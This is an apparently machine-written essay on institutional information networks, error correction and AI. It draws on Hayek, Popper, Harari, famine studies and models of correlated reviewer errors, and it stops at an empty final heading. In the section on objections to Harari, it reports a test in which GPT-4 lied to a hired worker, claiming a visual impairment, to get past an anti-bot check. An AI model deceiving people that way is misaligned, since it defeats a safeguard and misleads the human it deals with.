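# Information networks, AI, and the risk of error-prone or authoritarian institutions

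## The question and the terms it needs

In the study of institutions, an information network consists of the people, offices, records and machines that information passes between, and the paths it can take. Historians, economists and political theorists have used the idea to explain why some institutions find their mistakes early while others persist in them until the damage is very large. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the subject more important, because software now reads, sorts and summarises much of the material that clerks used to handle, and in some offices it also makes the decisions.

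The open question is whether the shape of such a network affects what AI does to an institution. AI might lead the institution to make more mistakes. It might also make the institution more authoritarian, meaning that people subject to its decisions can no longer contest them or remove those who make them. Either problem can occur without the other. A well-informed police state may make few mistakes by its own standards, while a tax office in a free country may make mistakes every day.

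### A ministry that pays benefits

Suppose a ministry pays housing benefit to a million households. Its information network includes the claimants, the caseworkers, the employers who report wages, the payments database, a program that scores claims for fraud, and the minister. The paths information takes between them matter as much as who is in the network. If claimants can send documents but can never see the file the ministry uses to judge them, a claimant whose file contains someone else's wages can't point out the mistake.

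In a centralised network, most information flows to one centre, which also makes the decisions. In a centralised benefits ministry, for example, every claim goes to headquarters, where one team or program applies one set of rules. In a distributed network, many parties hold information, exchange it directly and decide for themselves. Town offices in a distributed ministry would keep their own files, ask each other about people who move, and settle their own cases. Most real ministries fall between the two, and many are more centralised for some tasks than for others. They may set benefit rates nationally, for instance, but let local offices judge who qualifies.

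However it is organized, the ministry can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance pays someone who does not qualify, and a false rejection refuses someone who does. A ministry that relies on complaints will hear about many of its false rejections but very few of its false acceptances, because a family that is wrongly refused has good reason to complain and a family that is overpaid has none.

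A self-correcting mechanism finds and fixes an institution's errors even when those in charge would rather leave them alone. This last condition is the hardest to meet. A tribunal whose rulings bind a ministry meets it, unlike a suggestion box that the minister can ignore. An auditor who checks files at random and publishes the results meets only half of it, because someone else has to fix the errors the auditor finds.

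### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

The classic argument against centralised networks comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek was answering colleagues who believed that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. He conceded that if one mind held all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. But he argued that no mind ever holds them all, because they are scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces.

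Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might be in the best position to judge scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose the experts well. His argument, however, concerns what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine stands idle this week. To send such facts to a centre, someone has to turn them into statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. The decision may depend on a detail lost in this way. Hayek concluded that the planner must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

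The ministry has the same difficulty. A caseworker in a fishing town knows that a claimant's income jumped in June because the season had started, and will fall again in September. The form has a box for monthly income but none for the season, so headquarters sees a rise and cuts the benefit, even though nobody lied or was careless. The caseworker also has tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down or pass on, such as a sense of which odd-looking claims are honest.

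Local knowledge alone is not enough either, because people on the spot also need to fit their decisions to what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's answer was the price system, in which a price compresses what they need to know about events elsewhere into one number. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises and users of tin use less, without needing to know which of these happened. Demand for substitutes then rises, and the adjustment spreads through thousands of firms, most of which never learn the cause.

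This argument applies less fully to government than Hayek's admirers sometimes suppose, because a benefits office has no price to watch. Two town offices that never exchange files may both pay the same claimant. The case for distributed networks therefore depends on some easily shared signal that links the parts, which markets supply and most ministries would have to build. It also depends on an empirical premise about how much of the relevant knowledge is hard to write down and how quickly it goes out of date. Hayek granted that central planning would be far less daunting if plans could stand for long periods. Little would probably be lost if headquarters took over a pension that depends on age and years of contributions, but more would probably be lost with a disability benefit.

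### Centralisation and self-correction are separate properties

Centralisation does not determine whether a network can correct itself, although readers of Hayek's argument may easily conclude that it does. If the ministry that decides everything at headquarters gains an independent tribunal, information still flows to one centre, which still decides, but a wrongly refused claimant can now force a change. Spreading decisions out gives more people a chance to notice a mistake but does not oblige any of them to fix it. If a hundred town offices all work from the same faulty manual and each is free to ignore complaints, a claimant who moves from one town to the next meets the same error again.

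Real cases fill all four combinations.

| | With a self-correcting mechanism | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Centralised network** | US civil aviation, with one national regulator and an accident investigator outside it | China's Great Leap Forward, when the leadership set grain quotas on inflated harvest reports |
| **Distributed network** | Competitive trade in a raw material such as tin, where those who misjudge supply lose money | European witch trials, when many local courts convicted people on the same false belief |

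The aviation case shows what such a mechanism consists of. A single agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), draws the air routes, runs air traffic control and writes the safety rules for the whole United States. A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, to which the FAA belongs. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress took it out of the department in 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. An accident may point to a fault in the department's own work.

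The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, requires something similar of every country. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the investigating authority must be independent of the state's aviation authorities, and its sole objective must be to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The rule against apportioning blame presumably helps information flow as much as it helps fairness, since a controller who expects a prosecution has good reason to keep quiet. According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, investigators have twelve months to publish a final report and must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, which makes it harder to let an awkward case lapse.

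By the NTSB's own count, recipients had carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 safety recommendations it had closed as of August 2024. This is a good record for a body that can only recommend. But the percentage leaves out the roughly 2,800 recommendations still open (about 15,500 issued, minus those closed), and it gives a revised checklist the same weight as a redesigned airspace.

Five months later, on January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The Associated Press reported in *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026)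 that board members spoke of years of ignored warnings. People within the network knew of the danger, and the centre had the means to learn of it but did not use them.

The repair has also been slow. The board issued 50 recommendations in January 2026. Six months later its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was no closer to closing many of the serious gaps. One proposed fix concerns a cockpit receiver that, in the board's simulations, could have alerted the jet's crew to the helicopter 59 seconds before impact. By then, AVweb reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, the House and the Senate had each passed a safety bill but had left for the summer without agreeing on a common text.

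American aviation stays in the self-correcting cell mainly because investigators outside the regulator could establish what it had done wrong and publish the findings against it. But the placement is a matter of degree, and the mechanism is plainly better at finding errors than at fixing them. In some countries it fails even to find them. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (2026) reports that ICAO has acknowledged that some investigations have ended early or been passed to other organisations, with a late report or none. New guidance will encourage states with a conflict of interest to hand the inquiry to another state or to invite observers, but it applies only from November 2028.

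The tin market has a narrower kind of correction. A trader who misjudges supply loses money whether or not he admits the mistake, and no official has to rule on it. This works only for errors that cost the person who makes them, so a smelter that poisons a river may keep making a profit for years.

### Correcting a decision and replacing a ruler

Everything so far concerns wrong decisions, such as a refused claim or a badly placed helicopter route. A mechanism may also correct who holds power. The philosopher Karl Popper built his theory of democracy on this idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He complained that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) restated the question he wanted to ask instead: how can a state be arranged so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence?

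Popper's answer, dismissal by majority vote, does not assume that majorities are wise. He thought it hard, perhaps impossible, to write a constitution that safeguards against mistakes, and so he cared about how a government can be removed. In a passage reproduced in Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010), he also argued that a democratic constitution should rule out only one type of legal change, a change that would endanger its democratic character. This is presumably because voters can reverse most bad laws at the next election, but could not do so if a law abolished elections.

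A government can be good at correcting its decisions while blocking the replacement of its rulers. If the benefits ministry belonged to a dictatorship, the government might sincerely want to hear about corrupt clerks and unpaid claims. It might run an excellent complaints line, dismiss the clerks and repay the families, while imprisoning anyone who tried to found an opposition party. These corrections would make its rule more bearable and probably more secure. Evidence that an authoritarian government has become more responsive may therefore be accurate without showing that it has become less authoritarian. The complaints line also lasts only as long as the ruler allows it, and it is likely to fail when the error is the ruler's own.

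Democracies can have the opposite problem. Voters may remove a government, only for a ministry's faulty program to continue under the next one. Popper admitted that civil servants are difficult, if not impossible, to hold accountable. He also argued for two-party systems because, in his view, no party in a coalition is clearly responsible for anything. That preference is open to dispute, but his worry is sound because voters can punish only the errors they can trace to someone.

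A government that loses an election also can't tell from the vote count which of its rules did the harm. In 2006 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compared three accounts of how democratic institutions come to know things. The first was Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a large majority is very likely to be right if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not. The second held that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the most able ones. Anderson preferred the third, which she drew from John Dewey and which treats policy as an experiment. Citizens in different positions live with the results and report them through discussion, protest and elections, and the government revises the policy. She thought only this account made good sense of diversity, discussion and feedback together. As an example of failure, she described community forestry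 groups in South Asia that impaired their own ability to learn by suppressing women's participation. A benefits ministry has much the same problem if half its claimants cannot read its appeal form.

### Three rival claims about AI

Disagreement about AI and institutions mostly concerns three claims. They apply to different parts of the network, so more than one could be true of the same ministry.

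One view is that AI makes central control workable, because machines can record much of the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central authority could obtain, and can process far more of it than any human staff. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) develop this argument for firms and economies in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. According to Barcelona Metròpolis's review of *Nexus* (2025), the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that in politics AI could make totalitarianism efficient.

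The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace have defended another view, that AI makes the centre even less aware of what is happening. Where people are afraid to report bad news, a model learns from what they dared to say, and its output makes the same falsehoods sound more certain to the leadership.

The remaining claim is that AI spreads capability to more people and strengthens correction. A refused claimant who could never afford a lawyer can use a model to explain the rules and draft the appeal, and a journalist or auditor can use one to search ten thousand refusals for a pattern. How much this helps depends largely on whether anyone has a duty to answer, because a well-drafted appeal achieves little if the ministry is free to ignore it.

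## Historical cases: Harari's argument and its critics

Yuval Noah Harari bases his warning about AI on history. His Atlantic essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) gives a short version of the argument, which compares democracies and dictatorships as ways of processing data. His book *Nexus* (2024) gives a longer version, which starts in the Stone Age and adds several premises. The two versions reach slightly different conclusions about what AI will do for a dictator.

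### The argument, premise by premise

Harari argues that information need not represent anything. Wink (2025) quotes him as writing that its defining feature is "connection rather than representation". A hymn or a horoscope connects the people who share it, whether or not it is accurate. In an interview with Big Think, he gives the example of portraits of Jesus. Artists have made billions of them, but none is authentic, because no portrait survives from Jesus's lifetime. Fiction also takes no research, while an accurate account of a war or an economy takes time and money. Harari therefore expects truth to get lost if people simply produce more information.

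A large network has to get some facts right to function, but it also has to keep its members in line, and a simple, flattering story often does that better than the facts. According to Kirkus Reviews, Harari sees drawbacks both for societies that give up truth for order and for those that give up order for truth. Nazism and Stalinism are his extreme cases. In *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review for Philosophy Now, Robinson quotes Harari's description of them as "exceptionally powerful networks held together by exceptionally deluded ideas".

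Harari argues that the better networks are those that can find their own mistakes, as science and democracy largely can. He counts elections as a self-correcting mechanism, and Americans can also amend their constitution. A religion with a text it considers infallible largely lacks this ability, since believers cannot amend a text like the Quran. In a passage in Goodreads' *Nexus Quotes*, he adds that self-correcting mechanisms take substantial resources and that anyone who wants the truth must invest in them.

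In the 2018 essay, Harari treated democracies as distributed networks and dictatorships as centralised ones. He argued that with twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough to decide well. He gave this as one reason the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States.

AI might remove this bottleneck, and might even make concentrating information a strength, because machine learning works better with more data. Harari compares a government that holds everything about a billion people in one database with a society that respects privacy and has partial records on a million. He argues that the government will end up with much better algorithms. He concludes that authoritarian regimes' old habit of concentrating information "may become their decisive advantage".

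In the 2018 essay, Harari described AI as a loyal instrument that people should fear because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He had dropped this view by the time of *Nexus*, which describes AI as the first technology that can make decisions by itself. He now thinks a dictator who relies on AI may become its captive. If a program drafts the options, ranks the reports and names the suspects, it controls most of what the ruler can choose, and nobody else in the system has the authority to overrule it. In a democracy, courts, legislators and newspapers could also check its power. A dictator can't use terror to control an AI either, since, as Robinson remarks, it can't be sent to the gulag.

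Harari's remedy changed too. In 2018 he wanted laws on who owns data, and ways to keep distributed processing more efficient than centralised processing. He now asks for institutions that can notice and correct errors as they arise, because nobody can foresee how the technology will develop. This shifts the argument from processing capacity to error correction. Faster processing fixes a lack of capacity, but it does not give anyone the power to tell a ruler that he is wrong.

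### Witch trials and the printing press

Harari cites the European witch hunts of about 1500 to 1700 as evidence against the belief that more information drives out error. In Robinson's summary, the printing press flooded Europe with stories of a vast Satanic conspiracy, which stirred up the panic. The German inquisitor Heinrich Kramer wrote the best-known book of this kind, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, in the 1480s.

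No single centre directed the hunts. Printers published what sold, and many local courts tried people from their own communities. The courts made similar errors because they shared a story about a witch conspiracy and, in much of Europe, a procedure. Judges tortured the accused until she confessed, then asked whom else she had seen at the witches' gathering. The people she named became the next defendants. Each conviction looked like new evidence of the conspiracy, although it rested on the same assumption as the one before. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of condemned women, described this circular process in a 1631 book and argued that almost anyone would confess under such torture.

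The witch trials are a good counterexample to the idea that wide access to information is enough, but weaker evidence that printing caused the panic. The worst decades came around 1600, well over a century after Gutenberg, and Spee attacked the trials in a printed book. The Dutch Republic, which had one of the busiest book trades in Europe, stopped executing witches early in the seventeenth century.

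The witch trials also complicate any preference for dispersed networks, because in Spain the correction came from the central authority. After a trial at Logroño in 1610 sent people to the stake, the Spanish Inquisition sent one of its judges, Alonso de Salazar Frías, to the villages of Navarre. He returned with some 1,800 confessions, most of them from children, and reported that he had found no proof of any act of witchcraft. He wrote that there had been no witches until people began to talk and write about them. In 1614 the Inquisition's council in Madrid adopted strict rules of evidence, and its tribunals all but stopped executing witches. The Inquisition was surer of its doctrine than most institutions, yet it could correct this error, presumably because the council reviewed local verdicts at some distance from the panic.

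### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly raise China's farm and factory output. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 to 45 million.

False harvest reports came first. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), traces how the claims grew. On June 8, 1958, a commune in Henan announced a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September, the record claim for rice, from Guangdong, had reached roughly 450 tonnes a hectare, dozens of times what good land yields today. All 22 provinces in the paper's table overstated their 1958 output to Beijing. Jilin overstated least, by 13.4 percent, and Shandong overstated by 307.8 percent. Senior leaders began to worry about what to do with the apparent surplus. In 1959 they cut the area sown with grain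 and exported a record 4.16 million tons of it.

Ambition is one explanation for why officials reported grain that did not exist, even though they knew the state would come to collect it. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces by the party rank of their leaders. Alternate members of the Central Committee could still hope for full membership. Full members had almost no chance of further promotion because, as Farley (2011) explains in *Displays of Loyalty*, the Politburo had only about twenty members, most of them veterans of the years before 1949. Kung and Chen reported that the excess procurement ratio was about 3 percent higher under alternate members and that this meant about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. By their estimate, rank alone could explain 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

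Those figures are now too doubtful to rely on. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), an expression of concern by the editors of the American Political Science Review, warns that errors in the article's models and indicators may make its core findings unreliable. The original authors say their data are unavailable, so others cannot rerun the analysis on them. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) used a different design, comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades. He found a procurement gap three times the average gap. This supports the idea, but Kung was one of the original authors, so it is not an independent replication.

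Fear is a better-supported explanation. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), a draft paper covering about 1,400 counties, examines the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, in which the party branded nearly half a million people as enemies. In counties with heavier purges, officials later exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. Because heavily purged counties might have differed in other ways, the paper also compares counties that the Communists had occupied just before and just after a cut-off date in the civil war. Those occupied just after it had markedly more purge victims and higher famine mortality. The state claimed 80 to 90 percent of any surplus, so reporting an invented surplus created a debt of grain, and officials ransacked homes for grain that they accused farmers of hiding.

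From 1958 the central government also assigned most counties a grain yield target based on their location, and all the targets seem to have been unrealistic. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2019) compared counties on either side of the boundaries between target zones and found that higher targets led to excessive procurement and famine.

How much Beijing knew is harder to establish. Fan and colleagues estimated it from two flows of grain between 1954 and 1966. The centre decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. In 1959, provinces were already selling back more grain where the famine was worse, but the centre did not spare the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew and the centre did not. But a leadership that knew about the deaths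 and put exports and cities first would have left much the same record.

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) use data from 19 provinces to estimate that the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. People needed about 804 to stay alive. There was enough food overall, but it was in the wrong places. Yet death rates were higher where the land produced more grain per head, a pattern they found only in the famine years.

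They attribute it to the state's quota system, which fixed each region's quota in advance from past harvests and took a larger share from fertile regions. Counting a harvest often took more than a year, so the figures behind a quota were usually at least two years old. In their example, three regions each need 100 tons of food. Planners expect harvests to fall by a fifth in one year out of five and set quotas that equalise average consumption.

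| Tons of grain | Fertile region | Poorer region | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harvest, normal year** | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| **Harvest, bad year** | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| **Taken or given by the state** | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| **Left to eat, normal year** | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| **Left to eat, bad year** | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the country grows 336 tons and needs only 300, yet the fertile region goes hungry. A quota that planners could adjust after the harvest would have prevented this.

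To test the mechanism, Meng and colleagues estimated how far each province's harvest fell short of its target and compared the shortfall with deaths the following year. They did not trust the official harvest statistics, so they reconstructed output from weather, land and population. Mortality rose as the shortfall grew. By their rough calculation, inflexible quotas explain 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths. As a further check, they used the size of surviving birth cohorts in the 1990 census, which are smaller where the famine was worse.

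Slow counting and a rigid plan were enough to cause much of this damage, even if nobody lied. But the plan may have been rigid partly to guard against lying. Local leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain back and hold down later quotas, and they over-reported when they wanted to please their superiors. A state that takes a fixed amount whatever they report gives them less reason to lie, but it also cannot respond when they truthfully report a failed harvest.

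At least one truthful warning did reach China's top leaders. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised his concerns at a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, before that autumn's procurement. Many of his colleagues did not believe him, or blamed lax enforcement of the collective system, and Mao dismissed him from his post.

### Did the Soviet Union fail from overload or from incentives?

In 2018, Harari attributed the Soviet Union's failure to information overload, and he still gives a version of this explanation. He told Big Think that the Soviet Union had too few KGB agents to follow every citizen and too few analysts to make sense of what the agents would have learned. China under Mao had a similar bottleneck, with about seven men making virtually all decisions on grain procurement. But Meng and colleagues note that Mao cut their meetings from two a week to six a year, so a shortage of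 attention at the centre can also be a political choice.

The rival explanation is that people had reasons to send the centre false information and the centre had reasons to reject the truth. A Soviet factory manager who beat his target could expect a higher one the next year, so he concealed capacity, much as Chinese villages concealed grain. During Stalin's Terror, He and Wu note, local officials competed to enlarge their quotas for repression to show loyalty.

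The Soviet government's response to its 1937 census is especially hard to explain by overload. The census produced one simple number, a population of about 162 million, millions below what Stalin had led the country to expect. The famine of the early 1930s partly explained the shortfall. The government suppressed the result, arrested the statisticians responsible and held a new census in 1939.

AI would help with some of these faults more than others. If accurate reports pile up unread, software that reads them solves the problem directly, and Harari's 2018 conclusion follows. AI would also help with slow counting. A program that compared satellite images of the fields could have shown Beijing a failed harvest within weeks, without relying on village officials.

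False reports are a harder problem. Farrell objects to Harari's argument on the grounds that a model trained on false reports learns the falsehoods. Independent sensors can get around some lies, but only about things they can detect, and a garrison's loyalty is harder to detect than the state of a wheat field. Harari illustrates the advantage of centralisation with DNA and medical records, but this example avoids the difficulty because fear does not change a person's genome. A ruler who rejects accurate warnings, as Mao did at Lushan, can also reject a better forecast.

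On this evidence, incentives seem to explain more of the failure than capacity does. The estimate by Meng and colleagues is still a good reason to give capacity some weight, because a central government with timely harvest figures and flexible quotas might have saved millions of people even under Mao.

### Objections to the book

In Wink's summary, Harari contrasts the Qin empire and Stalin's Soviet Union with the more tolerant Roman Empire and the United States. Rome is an odd match for the United States because, although it left a good deal to its provinces, its subjects had no peaceful way to remove an emperor. The Soviet Union and the United States differed in wealth, war damage and much else besides their information networks. Such comparisons can illustrate Harari's argument but can't do much to test it. The famine studies are better evidence because they compare provinces or counties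 under a single regime.

Harari's concepts are also loose. If information is whatever connects people, then a harvest report, a hymn and a rumour all count, and it is unclear which of them overloads a dictator. "Self-correcting" is similarly loose. Harari told Big Think that a self-correcting mechanism lets an entity identify and correct its own mistakes, and Mao's government had one by that standard. In 1960 and 1961 it abandoned its most extreme policies, released 30 million tons of reserves and began importing grain, and by 1965 it had cut procurement from almost 30 percent of the harvest to about 10. China has had no famine since. But these corrections came after millions of deaths, when the leadership was ready to make them. Harari's argument works only with the stricter definition, which excludes such corrections.

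The blog essay *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4* argues that Harari overestimates how fast and how well self-correcting institutions work. This criticism is fair, since warnings went unheeded for years before the 2025 collision near Washington. The essay also objects that Harari assumes there is an accessible truth for institutions to converge on. This objection is less troubling, because an institution can discover that people are starving without knowing the whole truth.

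The charge of technological determinism applies better to the essay than to the book. The essay's title says that technology favours tyranny, and Harari wrote in it that AI would "almost certainly" help the powerful consolidate their power. He now says that new technologies change societies in a "non-deterministic" way, and notes that the telegraph, radio and television became the basis of both mass democracy and totalitarianism. This weaker claim is sensible, but it makes his account less useful for predicting whether AI will favour democracy or totalitarianism.

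Barcelona Metròpolis's review of *Nexus* makes a different objection, that Harari gives AI an agency and intent it does not have. The reviewer argues that AI depends on goals humans set, and that its misuse is no more inevitable than nuclear war has been. But in Harari's example of the captive dictator, the AI needs no ambitions of its own, because the ruler is captive once he can no longer check the options it presents. Humans can also set a goal without determining how the AI pursues it. Robinson retells a test in which GPT-4, assigned to get past an online puzzle meant to block bots, told a hired worker that it had a visual impairment. According to Harari, its programmers had never envisioned such a lie.

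### Bureaucracies that nobody understands

In interviews during 2026, Harari extended his warning about AI from dictators' offices to ordinary banks and ministries. Business Today reports his view that AIs are "bureaucratic natives", whereas humans evolved in forests and find offices unnatural. No bank employee can remember every transaction, but an AI system can retain enormous numbers of them. He expects AI to take over financial and legal systems and make them so complex that people can no longer follow them, which he calls "collective dementia". He thinks that in 10 or 20 years humans could be as unable to understand finance as cows are to understand the markets where people trade them. In *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, an Economist interview carried by Hindustan Times, he suggests that people may trust the AIs they deal with personally but still come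 to distrust the system behind them, because they cannot infer how or why it makes decisions.

This forecast has little substance. Harari offers an analogy and a date, and when his interviewer asked how people would buy bread in such a world, he answered that nobody knows. People also already depend on systems they do not understand. Few bank customers could explain how their payments clear, but they rely on there being someone who can, and whom a court or regulator can require to do so. The more serious part of Harari's worry is that there might no longer be anyone able to give that explanation.

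Correction depends on such people at several points. Suppose the housing-benefit ministry refuses a family's claim. The family has to suspect a mistake, which is easier if the ministry gives a reason. A tribunal then has to find the error, such as another person's wages in the file or a badly written rule. If the rule is at fault, somebody has to fix it without creating errors in the cases it handles well. When the only reason is a score that nobody can interpret, the family can say little more than that it disagrees, and the tribunal must either defer to the score or disregard it.

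An auditor can detect some errors without knowing how the program works, for example by checking a sample of refusals against the original documents or by submitting the same claim twice with only the postcode changed. This works as long as the auditor has an independent way to know the right answer. It stops working if one system keeps the records, judges the claims and writes the audit. Many judges in the witch trials were in a similar position. They understood their procedure, but the procedure itself produced the confessions that seemed to confirm it.

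## Formal models of how an institution's structure lets errors through

No two historical institutions differ only in their structure, so it is hard to tell from history how much damage structure does by itself. In a formal model, researchers can vary structure alone. They assume people with known error rates, connect them in different ways and calculate which mistakes get through. The results follow strictly from the assumptions, but they apply to a real institution only as far as it resembles the model.

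### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organizing reviewers who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a proposal, as when a plan needs the signatures of a department head and a minister. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when an inventor can take a rejected idea to another investor.

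Suppose two reviewers judge proposals independently, and each approves a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. A hierarchy approves a proposal only if both reviewers approve it, so a good proposal gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A polyarchy rejects a proposal only if both reviewers reject it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a good proposal and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for a bad one. It therefore approves good proposals with probability 0.96 and bad ones with probability 0.51.

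A benefits ministry may contain both structures. An auditor who can stop payments that a caseworker approved creates a hierarchy, and a tribunal that can grant claims that a caseworker refused creates a polyarchy. The audit reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections, and the tribunal does the reverse.

The better structure depends on how many bad proposals arrive and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the ministry receives 1,000 claims, 900 of them valid.

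| | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| **One caseworker** | 180 | 30 |
| **Hierarchy of two** | 324 | 9 |
| **Polyarchy of two** | 36 | 51 |

The hierarchy prevents 42 wrongful payments that the polyarchy would make, but it also refuses 288 more families who qualify. It is better only if a wrongful payment does at least about seven times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If 900 of the 1,000 claims were invalid, the hierarchy would be better even if a wrongful payment did only a tenth as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A drug regulator that receives mostly ineffective drugs is closer to the second case.

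A single reviewer falls exactly halfway between the two structures on both errors, so if reviews cost nothing, one of the two structures is always at least as good as a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weighed the cost of reviews against the gain from checking more carefully. They also studied committees, in which a set number of members must agree. With the same reviewers as before, a committee of three that decides by majority approves about 90 percent of good proposals and 22 percent of bad ones, making fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. The third member needs to review only the proposals on which the first two disagree.

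Someone has to decide how much each error matters before these calculations can be made. A wrongful payment costs the ministry money, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the family. A ministry that counts only its own losses will choose a strict structure even where this does more harm overall. AI makes such a choice easier to carry out. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which applies Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning to teams of people and machines, notes that developers can set a model's balance between the two errors, whereas human reviewers are hard to train to a particular balance and may apply it inconsistently. Headquarters could presumably make every office stricter by changing one setting, without adding reviewers or announcing a new rule.

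### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Two reviewers who trained together or rely on the same faulty record tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If each approves a given type of proposal with probability p, and their votes have correlation ρ, the probability that both approve is p² + ρp(1 − p). This equals p² when the votes are independent (ρ = 0) and rises to p when the second reviewer always votes like the first (ρ = 1).

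At ρ = 0.6, the hierarchy passes 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.216 of bad proposals, more than twice the share it passes when the reviewers are independent.

| | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchy, ρ = 0** | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| **Hierarchy, ρ = 0.6** | 0.736 | 0.216 |
| **Polyarchy, ρ = 0** | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| **Polyarchy, ρ = 0.6** | 0.864 | 0.384 |
| **Either structure, ρ = 1** | 0.80 | 0.30 |

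An independent auditor catches 70 percent of the bad proposals that the first reviewer let through. At ρ = 0.6 the auditor catches only 28 percent, and at ρ = 1 it catches none. Similarly, an independent tribunal approves 80 percent of the good claims that the caseworker refused, but only 32 percent at ρ = 0.6.

Now suppose the ministry's payments office runs every claim through an AI model, and its audit office runs the approved claims through the same model. If both submit the same file and the model gives the same answer each time, ρ is 1. The ministry then makes as many errors as it would with one reviewer, even though it has a hierarchy of two offices with separate buildings, budgets and directors. Staff who overrule the model, or auditors who collect their own documents, would lower ρ.

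The independence of American accident investigators protects them from pressure, but it would not protect them from a flaw in any software they shared with the regulator.

Reviewers may also agree more on some kinds of cases than on others. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's model to allow for this. If a well-forged payslip tends to fool both reviewers but their mistakes about honest claims are independent, ρ might be, for example, 0.6 for invalid claims and 0 for valid ones. The hierarchy then still refuses 36 percent of valid claims but now pays 21.6 percent of invalid ones. In the ministry with 900 valid claims, a wrongful payment would have to do about 17 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal to justify the hierarchy, up from about seven times.

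Li and Hai also show that in such cases unanimous approval can be weaker evidence for a claim than a divided vote. If one or two reviewers usually object to an honest claim by chance, a claim that every reviewer approves may be one of those that fool everybody.

Adding more reviewers does not solve this problem, because Condorcet's jury theorem holds only for independent voters. In Li and Hai's model, each reviewer gives a case a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cut-off. Part of the score is common to all reviewers, and the rest is individual. A bigger committee averages out the individual part but not the common part. If each reviewer is right with probability p, the majority's error rate approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as the committee grows, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point and ρ is the correlation between hidden scores. This correlation is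 at least as high as the correlation between votes. If each reviewer errs in 20 percent of cases and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, even an infinitely large committee errs in about 12 percent.

Sah (1991) had already raised a more practical objection to such promises. Moore and Shannon proved that a designer can build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts, but Sah points out that this requires an unlimited number of parts and therefore an unlimited budget. If the parts' errors are correlated, even an unlimited budget would not be enough. Experiments can measure how correlated AI models' errors are, and Li and Hai's own data on votes from 28 language models suggest that the correlation is substantial.

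### A more accurate algorithm can lower the quality of decisions

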